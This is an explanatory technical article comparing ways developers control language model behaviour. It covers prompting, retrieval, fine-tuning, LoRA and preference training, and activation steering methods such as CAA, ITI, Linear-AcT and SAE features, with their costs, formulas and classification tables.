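# Internal and external ways of controlling AI model behaviour: costs and trade-offs

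## How a language model produces text and where it can be changed

A large language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next fragment is. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text, then adapt them to, for instance, answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or quote this year's prices instead of last year's. A developer can make these changes from outside, by rewriting the model's input, supplying it with documents or training it further on examples of good answers. The developer can also make them from inside, by finding and changing the numbers in the model that represent a concept or fact. The two approaches differ in cost, reliability and side effects. Developers face the same choice with models that interpret or generate images.

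Suppose an internet provider runs a support assistant on a language model. A customer types "hey, my router keeps dropping out, what do I do?", and the model matches the tone and opens its reply with "Hey!". The provider wants formal replies, and it can intervene at six places: the input, retrieved text, activations, a few selected weights, all the weights, or the output probabilities. Following the customer's message through the model is the easiest way to see them.

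### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers, which process each token using only that token and the ones before it. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers depending on the model's size. A stack of layers then updates that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to it.

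A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, the vector $h_i$ of token $i$ passes through layer $\ell$ like this:

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

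The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is an activation, which the model computes afresh for every request, so changing it affects only that request. The numbers inside Attn and MLP are weights. Training sets them and they stay the same for every customer, so changing one affects every request until someone changes it back.

Attention itself works through three further vectors. Each attention head (a layer has many, running in parallel) multiplies a token's activation by weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It scores the current token's query against the keys of the tokens available to it, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values:

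$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. This is how "router", or an instruction placed earlier in the text, can affect what the model computes at the end of the customer's question.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For example, "Hey" might get 0.4 and "Good" 0.1. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

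Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its output stays there unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The same is true of a vector that a developer adds, and later layers process it as they would an earlier layer's output.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In decoding, it produces the rest one token at a time. The software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Each decoding step compares the newest token's query with the stored keys and adds one new set of keys and values per layer to the cache.

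The cache is large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size for one request as

$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times D \times S \times b \ \text{bytes},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads, $D$ the dimension of each head, $S$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At two bytes per number it needs 320 KiB for each token, or about 40 GiB for an input of 128K tokens. A 200-token instruction to write formally would take up some 63 MiB.

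Prefill and decoding also strain the hardware differently. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes prefill as compute-bound, or limited by the speed of arithmetic. Decoding is memory-bound because the chip loads huge weight matrices to produce a single token, uses them once and sits partly idle while it waits for more data. A longer input adds arithmetic during prefill and increases the number of stored keys and values the chip must fetch at every later step.

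Li and colleagues explain that when many requests begin with identical text, serving software can reuse the stored keys and values for that text and compute only the part that differs. This can remove much of the prefill work. It works well for a provider's standing instructions, but mostly not for documents fetched to answer one customer's question.

### Changing the input

Prompting means putting instructions or examples into the model's input. Chat software assigns every message a role, traditionally system, user or assistant (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The system prompt holds the developer's instructions, which the customer does not normally see. The provider could write "Answer in formal English, without slang or contractions" and add two or three example replies. Prompting does not change the weights. When the model runs, the instruction changes the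 activations of later tokens through attention. Deleting the instruction undoes the change, though formal replies already in a conversation remain part of the input and may keep later replies formal for a while.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also works through the input, but software selects the text for each request. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed a vector for each. For every question, their system found the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's vector and added them to the model's input. They trained the query encoder and the generator together, but the term RAG now also covers systems that add retrieved text to the input without changing the model. The provider might retrieve its style guide this way, although retrieval suits facts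 such as current refund terms better. The provider can update or undo what it has added by replacing or removing documents. The model can also answer from its weights. On one question-answering test, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained it.

### Changing the weights by training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example responses, here customer messages paired with formal answers. For an input $x$ and an example answer $y$, training adjusts the weights to reduce

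$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is the objective of the original training with one difference: as Lambert explains, developers leave the tokens of the input out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not customers' questions. Full fine-tuning can move every weight. It happens before deployment, and afterwards the assistant answers formally with no instruction in its input. Going back means reloading a saved copy of the old weights, which also discards everything else the model learned in the same run.

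LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so $BA$ has low rank and there are few numbers to train. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while at rank 4 $A$ and $B$ together hold about 98,000. The provider can keep the addition in a separate file and load it when needed, or merge it into the weights, which leaves the model's speed unchanged. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights, so LoRA is much easier to undo than full fine-tuning.

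Alignment training uses judgements about answers, from people or from a model applying written principles. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations written by a team of 40 contractors, had the contractors rank alternative outputs, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. SFT pushes the model towards one given answer token by token, whereas preference training compares whole responses and so also shows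 the model what to avoid. The provider's staff would mark which of two replies has the better tone. The result is again a new set of weights, and the developer can undo the change in the same ways as with SFT or, if they trained a LoRA addition, as with LoRA.

### Changing activations, selected weights and output probabilities

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In the simplest form, a developer who wants to change how formal the model's writing is runs it on formal and informal texts and subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other at a chosen layer. The developer then multiplies the resulting vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream as the model writes. The developer can restore the original model at once by no longer adding the vector. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), these methods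 depend on choices of layer and direction that are specific to an architecture, and they can degrade fluency or reasoning.

A developer can also edit selected weights. If researchers have located the weights that store a particular fact, such as the length of the router's warranty, they can compute a small change to those weights and leave the rest alone. This is the usual form of internal knowledge editing. The edit applies to every later request, and reversing it requires a record of the old values.

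The last opportunity to change the text comes after the final layer, when software can lower the probability of "Hey" or forbid the word outright before picking a token. Ouyang and colleagues mention word blocking among earlier attempts to make chatbots safer, along with methods that use a second, usually smaller model to guide the first one's output. A word filter is trivial to switch off, but it controls tone only crudely, since a sentence can be casual without containing any banned words.

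### Internal and external control

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether they modify the weights (fine-tuning), the input (prompting) or the activations (steering). Internal and external control differ instead in whether someone chooses which internal part of the model to change. Internal control changes behaviour by acting on activations or weights that someone has identified as carrying a concept or fact. External control changes behaviour through inputs, retrieved text, or training on examples and preferences.

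By this definition, SFT and alignment training are external even though they change the model's weights, because the developer supplies examples and the training algorithm determines which weights change and by how much. LoRA is also external. Hu and colleagues restricted their additions to the attention matrices for simplicity and to save parameters, not because they had found the relevant behaviour there.

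Some methods fit neither definition neatly. A filter on output probabilities doesn't change the input or target a specific internal component. Some steering methods learn their intervention from examples, using the same kind of optimisation as fine-tuning. Even prompting can be described in internal terms. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) models it as a form of activation steering that acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others.

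### Cost, efficacy and side effects

For the provider, efficacy is how far the intervention makes replies formal. A side effect is any other change relative to the unmodified model, such as wrong advice about the router or refusals of harmless questions. Ouyang and colleagues found a side effect they call an "alignment tax", in which their models did worse after RLHF on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of the original kind of training back in.

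If a method costs $F$ to set up and adds $c$ to the cost of each request, its total cost over $N$ requests is $F + cN$. A fine-tuned model with a high $F$ and no added cost per request becomes cheaper than a long prompt once $N$ exceeds the difference in set-up cost divided by the prompt's cost per request. The long prompt can therefore be cheaper for a pilot with fifty users but more expensive at a million requests a day.

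| Method | One-time cost | Added cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Writing and testing the instruction | Extra tokens in prefill and in the KV cache |
| RAG | Building the document index, then keeping it current | A search, plus the tokens of the retrieved text |
| Activation steering | Collecting contrasting texts; choosing layer and strength | A vector addition at each steered layer and token |
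| Editing selected weights | Locating the weights and computing the edit | None |
| SFT and alignment training | Data, a training run, storage of a new model | None |
| LoRA | Data and a lighter training run | None if merged; a small extra multiplication if not |
| Changing output probabilities | A word list, or a second model | An adjustment at every token, plus any second model's run |

Developers can sometimes shift costs from answering questions to training. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) addresses the storage and inference costs that RAG adds. Its method first runs a model with retrieved evidence as a teacher, then trains a separate memory to correct the same model's logits when it works without that evidence. The provider would pay for retrieval during training, and answering a customer's question would no longer require a search, though it would still require running the memory.

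## How interventions on activations work

The simplest activation steering methods find one vector and add it to the model's activations at every token, while newer ones compute a separate change for each request or token.

### The difference of means

For the internet provider, the simplest steering vector is the average activation on formal replies, $\mu^+$, minus the average on casual ones, $\mu^-$, at one layer:

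$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

While the model writes, software replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the formal texts average (3,1) and the casual ones (1,1), then $v$ = (2,0). With $\alpha$ = 0.5, an activation of (2,1) becomes (3,1), which is the formal average. With $\alpha$ = −0.5, it becomes (1,1), the casual average. With $\alpha$ = 5, it becomes (12,1), which is far from anything the model computed on either set of texts, and the later layers may well turn it into nonsensical text.

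The second number doesn't change because its average is the same in both groups. Whether the averages match depends on the choice of texts. If the second number tracked the topic, and the formal replies were mostly about bills while the casual ones were about routers, the averages might be (3,2) and (1,1). The vector would then be (2,1), and steering towards formality would also steer towards bills.

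Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses closely matched texts to avoid this. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The texts in each pair differed only in the final answer letter. The researchers recorded the activation at that letter, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, and added the result to the model's activations at every position after the user's prompt. This takes no training, only ordinary runs of the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's. The pairing therefore matters only because it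 gives both groups the same questions.

CAA developed from cruder methods. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used gradient descent to find, for each sentence, the vector that made a frozen GPT-2 most likely to produce it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needed no optimisation and subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over many pairs. For concepts with no obvious opposite to collect texts for, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead subtracts the average activation over a sample of training data.

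The developer still has to choose a layer, token positions and a strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) looks for ways to make these choices with less computation. It uses a check that Braun proposed, which projects all the examples onto the line through the two averages and measures how far apart the groups lie relative to their spread. It also compares ways of averaging over the tokens of whole responses, because in earlier tests vectors from multiple-choice answers transferred only partly to open-ended writing.

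Strength is awkward because activations differ in size between layers and models. The same $\alpha$ can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) explains. Its remedy is to scale $v$ to length 1, written $\hat v$, and set the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat v.$$

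In the example, (2,1) has length 2.24, so a strength of 0.5 moves it by 1.12, to (3.12,1).

### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one vector to every activation makes sense only if formality corresponds to roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. This assumption is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In the best-known example, from older word models, the vector for "queen" lay close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed "male to female" vector. Such results depend heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that the word model GloVe solved 75% of these analogies on one benchmark but under 30% on a larger one.

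The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Days of the week are evidence against the strong version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle when they add days to a date. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector moves every day forward by one. The exact geometry is in dispute, as the title of *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) indicates.

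The weak version is hard to refute but doesn't help the provider much, because a direction for gender in one model is no evidence of a direction for formality in another. Even within one model, whether a feature has a direction can depend on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers recovered whether a square held a black or a white stone only 62–75% of the time, but whether it held "my" stone or "yours" 99% of the time.

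Steering requires something more modest. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it, following earlier work by Park and others, as

$$\Pr(m = 1 \mid \ell + \alpha \bar\ell_m) > \Pr(m = 1 \mid \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is an activation, $m$ an attribute such as formality and $\bar\ell_m$ its direction. Adding the direction makes the attribute more likely. The model may represent formality in other ways too, and it need not use this particular direction when it writes formally without steering. The inequality can also hold at moderate strengths and fail at large ones.

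According to Lee and colleagues, the main mathematical results on steering cover only the last layer, just before the model computes its output probabilities. Developers usually steer in the middle layers, where those results don't apply. Support for steering there comes from experiments, which have to be repeated for each concept and model.

### Inference-time intervention

A classifier can also supply the direction. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted LLaMA models to repeat fewer common misconceptions. They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from the TruthfulQA benchmark, each with a label of true or false, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they trained a linear classifier,

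$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x),$$

to predict the label from the head's output $x$. Many classifiers did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% on held-out pairs.

Their method, ITI, changes only the $K$ heads with the most accurate classifiers. It adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to each of these heads' outputs at every generated token. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta$, so $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations and means something similar in every head. Li and colleagues found good values of $K$ and $\alpha$ by trial, and suggest that users who care most about avoiding false answers increase $\alpha$, even though this makes the model somewhat less helpful.

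The classifier's direction can differ from the difference of means. Suppose the averages are again (3,1) and (1,1), and within each group a high first number usually comes with a high second number. If both numbers vary equally and their correlation is 0.8, the best linear classifier points along (1,−0.8). Subtracting part of the second number cancels variation unrelated to formality, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. However, adding this vector to an activation lowers the second number, even though formal and casual texts have the same average there.

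A good detector can therefore be a poor steering vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts, that classifier directions detected concepts about as well as differences of means but steered considerably worse. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of direction for ITI. Panickssery and colleagues describe ITI as moving activations along the line between the true and false averages, a version in which the classifiers choose the attention heads and the averages supply the direction.

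### Linear-AcT

A fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount. It can give them the right average, but it leaves their spread as it was. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, found that activations in Gemma-2-2B spread out differently for toxic and non-toxic sentences. Their method, Linear-AcT, corrects both the average and the spread by giving each dimension $a$ of the activation its own straight-line map:

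$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta.$$

The method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. In one dimension, the cheapest plan matches the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. Linear-AcT sorts the values from the source texts and the target texts, matches them in order and fits a line by least squares:

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_i \tilde b_i}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a.$$

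Here $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the two averages, and $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_i$ are the sorted values minus those averages. If casual texts give the values 0, 1 and 2 and formal texts give 3, 5 and 7, the map is $2a + 3$, which turns the first set exactly into the second. Adding the difference of means, 4, to each casual value would produce 4, 5 and 6, which have the right average but too little spread.

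The data are two sets of a few hundred sentences, which need not form pairs. The software fits the maps one layer at a time, running the model with the earlier maps in place, because a change in one layer alters what reaches the next. The user then sets a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that blends the original activation with the transformed one:

$$h' = (1-\lambda)h + \lambda T(h).$$

When Linear-AcT is used to suppress something, by default it does not change activation values outside the range observed in the source texts. The fitted line is least reliable outside that range.

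Rodríguez and colleagues show that CAA and ITI are special cases of a linear map in which $\omega$ = 1. Linear-AcT is more general, but it treats each dimension separately and so ignores correlations between them. It is also harder to combine with other interventions. A developer who wants replies that are both formal and brief can add two steering vectors, but AcT has no comparable way of composing its maps, as *First-Order Steering* (2026) points out. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) catalogues several other methods that instead rotate the activation, which changes its direction but not its length.

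### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

The methods so far begin with a concept and examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a large stock of candidate directions before anyone has named a concept. It addresses a problem called superposition. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, a model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features:

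$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j.$$

The vectors $d_j$ form a learned dictionary, often with many thousands of entries. The numbers $f_j$ measure how active each feature is, and nearly all are zero for any given token. Researchers train the SAE on unlabelled text to reproduce the model's activations with as few active features as possible. Language models then write a short description of each feature.

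To steer, the provider would find a feature with a description like "formal business correspondence" and add $\alpha d_j$ at each token, as with a difference of means. It could instead clamp the feature, which means fixing $f_j$ at a chosen value. If $f_j$ is 2 at some token and the target is 10, the software adds $8d_j$ there. Addition requires only $d_j$, but clamping also requires the SAE's encoder to compute $f_j$ at every token. Anthropic used clamping in its best-known demonstration, which raised a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet until the model kept bringing up the bridge.

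Steering with an SAE depends heavily on choosing the right feature. Wu and colleagues tested existing SAEs for Gemma models and found that they steered poorly. They say this is partly because automatic feature descriptions tend to capture particular words and miss broader ideas. Choosing the feature that best separated their labelled examples gave slightly worse results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes their ranking of methods and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

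### Learning the vector with ReFT-r1

Averages and classifiers describe how activations differ between texts, but they don't directly measure how adding the resulting vector changes the output. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside AxBench, trains the vector for its effect on the output. The training data for each concept are 72 responses that express it, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered. Gradient descent adjusts only a vector $w$, not the model's weights.

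During training, ReFT-r1 first computes a score for each token,

$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It averages the $k$ highest scores in the text and adds $w$, multiplied by that average, to every activation. The training objective is

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \mathrm{TopK}} |s_i|.$$

The first term is the fine-tuning loss, computed with the intervention in place, which is lower when the vector makes the example responses more likely. The second term penalises scores outside the top $k$, which encourages $w$ to pick out a few relevant tokens. The same vector is thus trained both to detect the concept and to produce it.

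After training, ReFT-r1 is as simple as CAA, because the software adds $\alpha w$ to the activation at every token. To set $\alpha$, Wu and colleagues tried multiplying the highest detection score for the concept by each of 14 factors and kept the factor that worked best on a separate set of instructions. The size of the shift depends on the text only during training, so the label "adaptive", which a later comparison of steering methods gives ReFT-r1, fits only that stage.

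*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that optimised vectors and steering functions are more complex to train and harder to interpret than a difference of means, and have more settings to tune.

### Adapting the strength to each token

Adding a constant vector changes the activations for "Hey" and "router" in the same way, though only "Hey" has much to do with tone. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that adding the same vector everywhere ignores variation between inputs and can distort useful information. Their method changes at most 100 individual dimensions, each in proportion to its current value. It chooses the dimensions that were most consistently higher (or lower) in good responses than in bad ones. *IDEEA* (2026) also adapts to the input without training. It clusters the example activations, computes several directions and picks one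 to suit the current activation.

Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), the method of Heyman and Vandeputte, learns where to act by imitating a prompt's uneven effect across tokens. It does so with a gate:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,z.$$

The vector $z$ sets the direction of the change, while $w$ and $b$ determine its size from the activation. In two dimensions, let $z$ = (1,0), $w$ = (0,1), $b$ = −1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5. For the activation (2,1), the gate gives 0, so the activation stays the same. For (2,3), it gives 2, and the activation becomes (3,3).

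The training data are pairs of prompts that differ only in an instruction such as "answer formally". The model answers the prompt that contains the instruction, and a second model can filter out answers that are incoherent or not formal. The model then processes each answer twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the plain prompt with PSR switched on. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of activations at the steered layer and all later ones. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested training PSR to make the answers more likely, which can work better when a single direction approximates the prompt's effect poorly.

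A user can apply PSR at one layer or at every layer, and sets a single $\alpha$ for the whole response. The input no longer contains the instruction, but the developer needed a working prompt to train its replacement.

### Generating the intervention from a description

All these methods need new examples, or at least a suitable feature, for each new concept, whereas *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) needs only a description. It uses a trained hypernetwork, which is a network that produces parameters for another network. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "write in formal English" and outputs a single steering vector, which the software adds at every token position. In the best version, the hypernetwork also takes the steered model's activations on the user's request, so the same description can yield different vectors for different requests.

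Preparing the hypernetwork takes a lot of work. Sun and colleagues used about 16,000 concepts with 72 requests each, and trained the hypernetwork to produce vectors that made the frozen model's responses express the concept. They needed no counterexamples. The largest hypernetwork for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 had about as many parameters as Gemma-2 itself. Once the hypernetwork is trained, a new concept requires no further training, though the user still chooses how strongly to apply the vector.

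FLAS (flow-based activation steering) also works from a description, but moves each activation in several small steps. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network to compute a velocity $v(h,t,c)$, the direction and speed at which activation $h$ should move at time $t$ for concept $c$. The software follows it for a total time $T$ in $N$ steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v\!\left(h_k, \frac{kT}{N}, c\right).$$

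Suppose the velocity is $(4 - h_1, 0)$, where $h_1$ is the activation's first number, so that movement slows as $h_1$ approaches 4. With $T = 1.5$ and three steps, each step covers 0.5 units of time. The activation (2,1) moves to (3,1), then (3.5,1), then (3.75,1). A single step of 1.5 units would overshoot 4 and reach (5,1). If the velocity were the same everywhere, the number of steps would make no difference, and FLAS would be the same as adding a fixed vector with strength $T$.

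Jin and colleagues used three steps at layer 20. A single step did clearly worse, and ten gave no measurable gain over three. The velocity network is a small transformer block, with 97.6 million trainable parameters for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. It takes in the concept's description through one attention layer and the surrounding text through another, so the path can differ from token to token. They trained it on the same pool of 16,000 concepts, again without counterexamples, and varied $T$ at random between 0.5 and 2 so that users could adjust it later. They also penalized the network for moving activations the same way for different concepts. They then used $T$ = 2 for every concept, whereas AxBench's vectors had needed a separate search for each.

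The methods differ most in how much preparation they require and how much they leave to the user:

| Method | Data | What is fitted or trained | What runs at each token | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Contrasting pairs | Nothing beyond an average | One vector addition | Layer, positions, strength |
| ITI | Texts with true/false labels | A classifier per attention head | An addition in each selected head | Number of heads, strength |
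| Linear-AcT | Source and target texts | A line per dimension | A multiplication and an addition per dimension | Layers, $\lambda$ |
| SAE feature | Large unlabelled corpus | The SAE | One vector addition, plus the encoder if clamping | Feature, layer, strength |
| ReFT-r1 | Responses with and without the concept | One vector | One vector addition | Layer, strength |
| PSR | Prompt pairs and the model's own answers | A direction and a gate per steered layer | The gate, then a scaled addition | One layer or all, strength |
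| HyperSteer | Responses for thousands of concepts | A hypernetwork | One vector addition, after one hypernetwork run per request | Description, strength |
| FLAS | Responses for thousands of concepts | A velocity network | Three runs of the velocity network | Description, flow time $T$ |

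## What separates internal from external control

ReFT-r1 and fine-tuning both learn from example responses by gradient descent. ReFT-r1 counts as internal control because the developer picks the vector's layer and concept in advance, while fine-tuning counts as external. Other methods fit the two labels less well.

### Place, selection and persistence

Soft prompts are hard to classify as internal or external control because they are inputs produced by training. They are vectors that software inserts before the vectors for the user's words, and the model processes both in the same way. Gradient descent sets their values while the model's weights stay frozen. They need not match any token in the vocabulary, so no one could type them. Ostermann and colleagues group soft prompts with LoRA instead of with prompting.

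Steering can be just as hard to classify. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method called JoLA, in which training determines both the steering vectors and where to add them. A developer who uses JoLA changes activations without first finding out what they represent.

Even the distinction between changing activations and changing weights is not always clear. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output at every token has the same effect as storing that vector in the model's weights, as a constant that the layer always adds.

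Three criteria help sort these cases: place (which part of the computation changes), selection (how the developer arrives at the change), and persistence (how long the change lasts).

| Method | Place | Selection | Persistence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input tokens | A person writes the text | While the text stays in the input | External |
| RAG | Input tokens | A search picks documents | Usually one request | External |
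| Soft prompts | Vectors in front of the input | Training on examples | While software inserts them | External |
| SFT, alignment training | All weights | Training on examples or preferences | Until someone reloads the old weights | External |
| LoRA | Additions to weight matrices | Training on examples | While loaded, or as for SFT if merged | External |
| CAA, Linear-AcT | Activations | Statistics of contrasting texts | While switched on | Internal |
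| ITI | Outputs of attention heads | Classifiers rank the heads | While switched on | Internal |
| SAE feature | Activations | Someone picks a feature | While switched on | Internal |
| ReFT-r1, PSR | Activations | Training on examples of one concept | While switched on | Internal, but close to fine-tuning |
| HyperSteer, FLAS | Activations | A trained network converts a description | While switched on | Internal, but close to fine-tuning |
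| Trained adapters at every layer | Activations | Training on examples of a task | While loaded | External |
| Editing selected weights | A few weights | Someone locates a fact | Until someone restores the old values | Internal |
| Changing output probabilities | Logits | A word list or a second model | While switched on | Neither |

Whether a method counts as internal or external control depends more on how it selects what to change than on where it acts. Adapters trained at every layer act on activations, so most papers would call them steering. But no one has identified those activations as carrying a particular concept, so by this test the adapters belong with fine-tuning.

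Whether a change persists depends largely on how the developer stores it. Ostermann and colleagues describe parameter-efficient fine-tuning as non-persistent, which is true of a LoRA file that software loads on demand but not of one merged into the weights.

### How far steering can imitate a weight change

Adila and colleagues compare place directly, by working out what a small change to activations and a small change to weights each do to the same MLP. Most current language models use a gated MLP. Two matrices, $W_g$ and $W_u$, each turn the activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers. A nonlinear function $\phi$ converts the first list into gates, which multiply the second list entry by entry (written $\odot$). A third matrix, $W_d$, brings the result $m$ back to the size of an activation:

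$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u, \qquad a_g = W_g h, \quad a_u = W_u h.$$

A first-order analysis keeps the terms proportional to a small change and drops its squares and products. Steering the input by $\Delta h$ changes the output by about

$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big].$$

Fine-tuning the three matrices changes it by about

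$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big].$$

The brackets have the same form, so steering can imitate changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$ if some $\Delta h$ makes $W_g\Delta h$ close to $\Delta W_g h$ and $W_u\Delta h$ close to $\Delta W_u h$. Changing $W_d$ adds the extra term $(\Delta W_d)m$. Suppose an MLP has a single number, 3, for $m$ and (1,0) for $W_d$, so its output is (3,0). Steering the input can change $m$ to 4 and the output to (4,0), but the second number stays at zero. Adding (0,0.5) to $W_d$ instead gives (3,1.5). Real MLPs are much less restricted, but the steering has to work for every token, a requirement that Adila and Cooper call "really restrictive" in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier blog post on the same work.

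Steering after the MLP solves this problem, since adding (0,1.5) to the output reproduces the change exactly. But this position limits adapters, which are small trained networks that compute their change from the current activation. An adapter placed right after the MLP can use only the MLP's output. The layer then adds that output to the residual stream, which also carries the output of attention and of earlier layers, so an adapter placed after the whole layer can use all of these. A fixed vector has the same effect in either position.

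In the extreme case where $W_d$ is zero, the MLP outputs zero for every token, and an adapter that depends only on this output can add only a constant. Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output in a Llama 3.2 model had 40–70% of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer. Steering after the block is not always more flexible, because a linear adapter cannot always separate the parts that are summed in the block's output.

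### Accuracy with 0.04% of the parameters

Adila and colleagues put a low-rank adapter after every block. In its linear form it computes

$$h' = h + W_2 W_1 h,$$

where $W_1$ reduces the activation to a few numbers and $W_2$ expands them again. This is LoRA's idea applied to the residual stream, and one could equally describe it as adding a new weight matrix to each layer.

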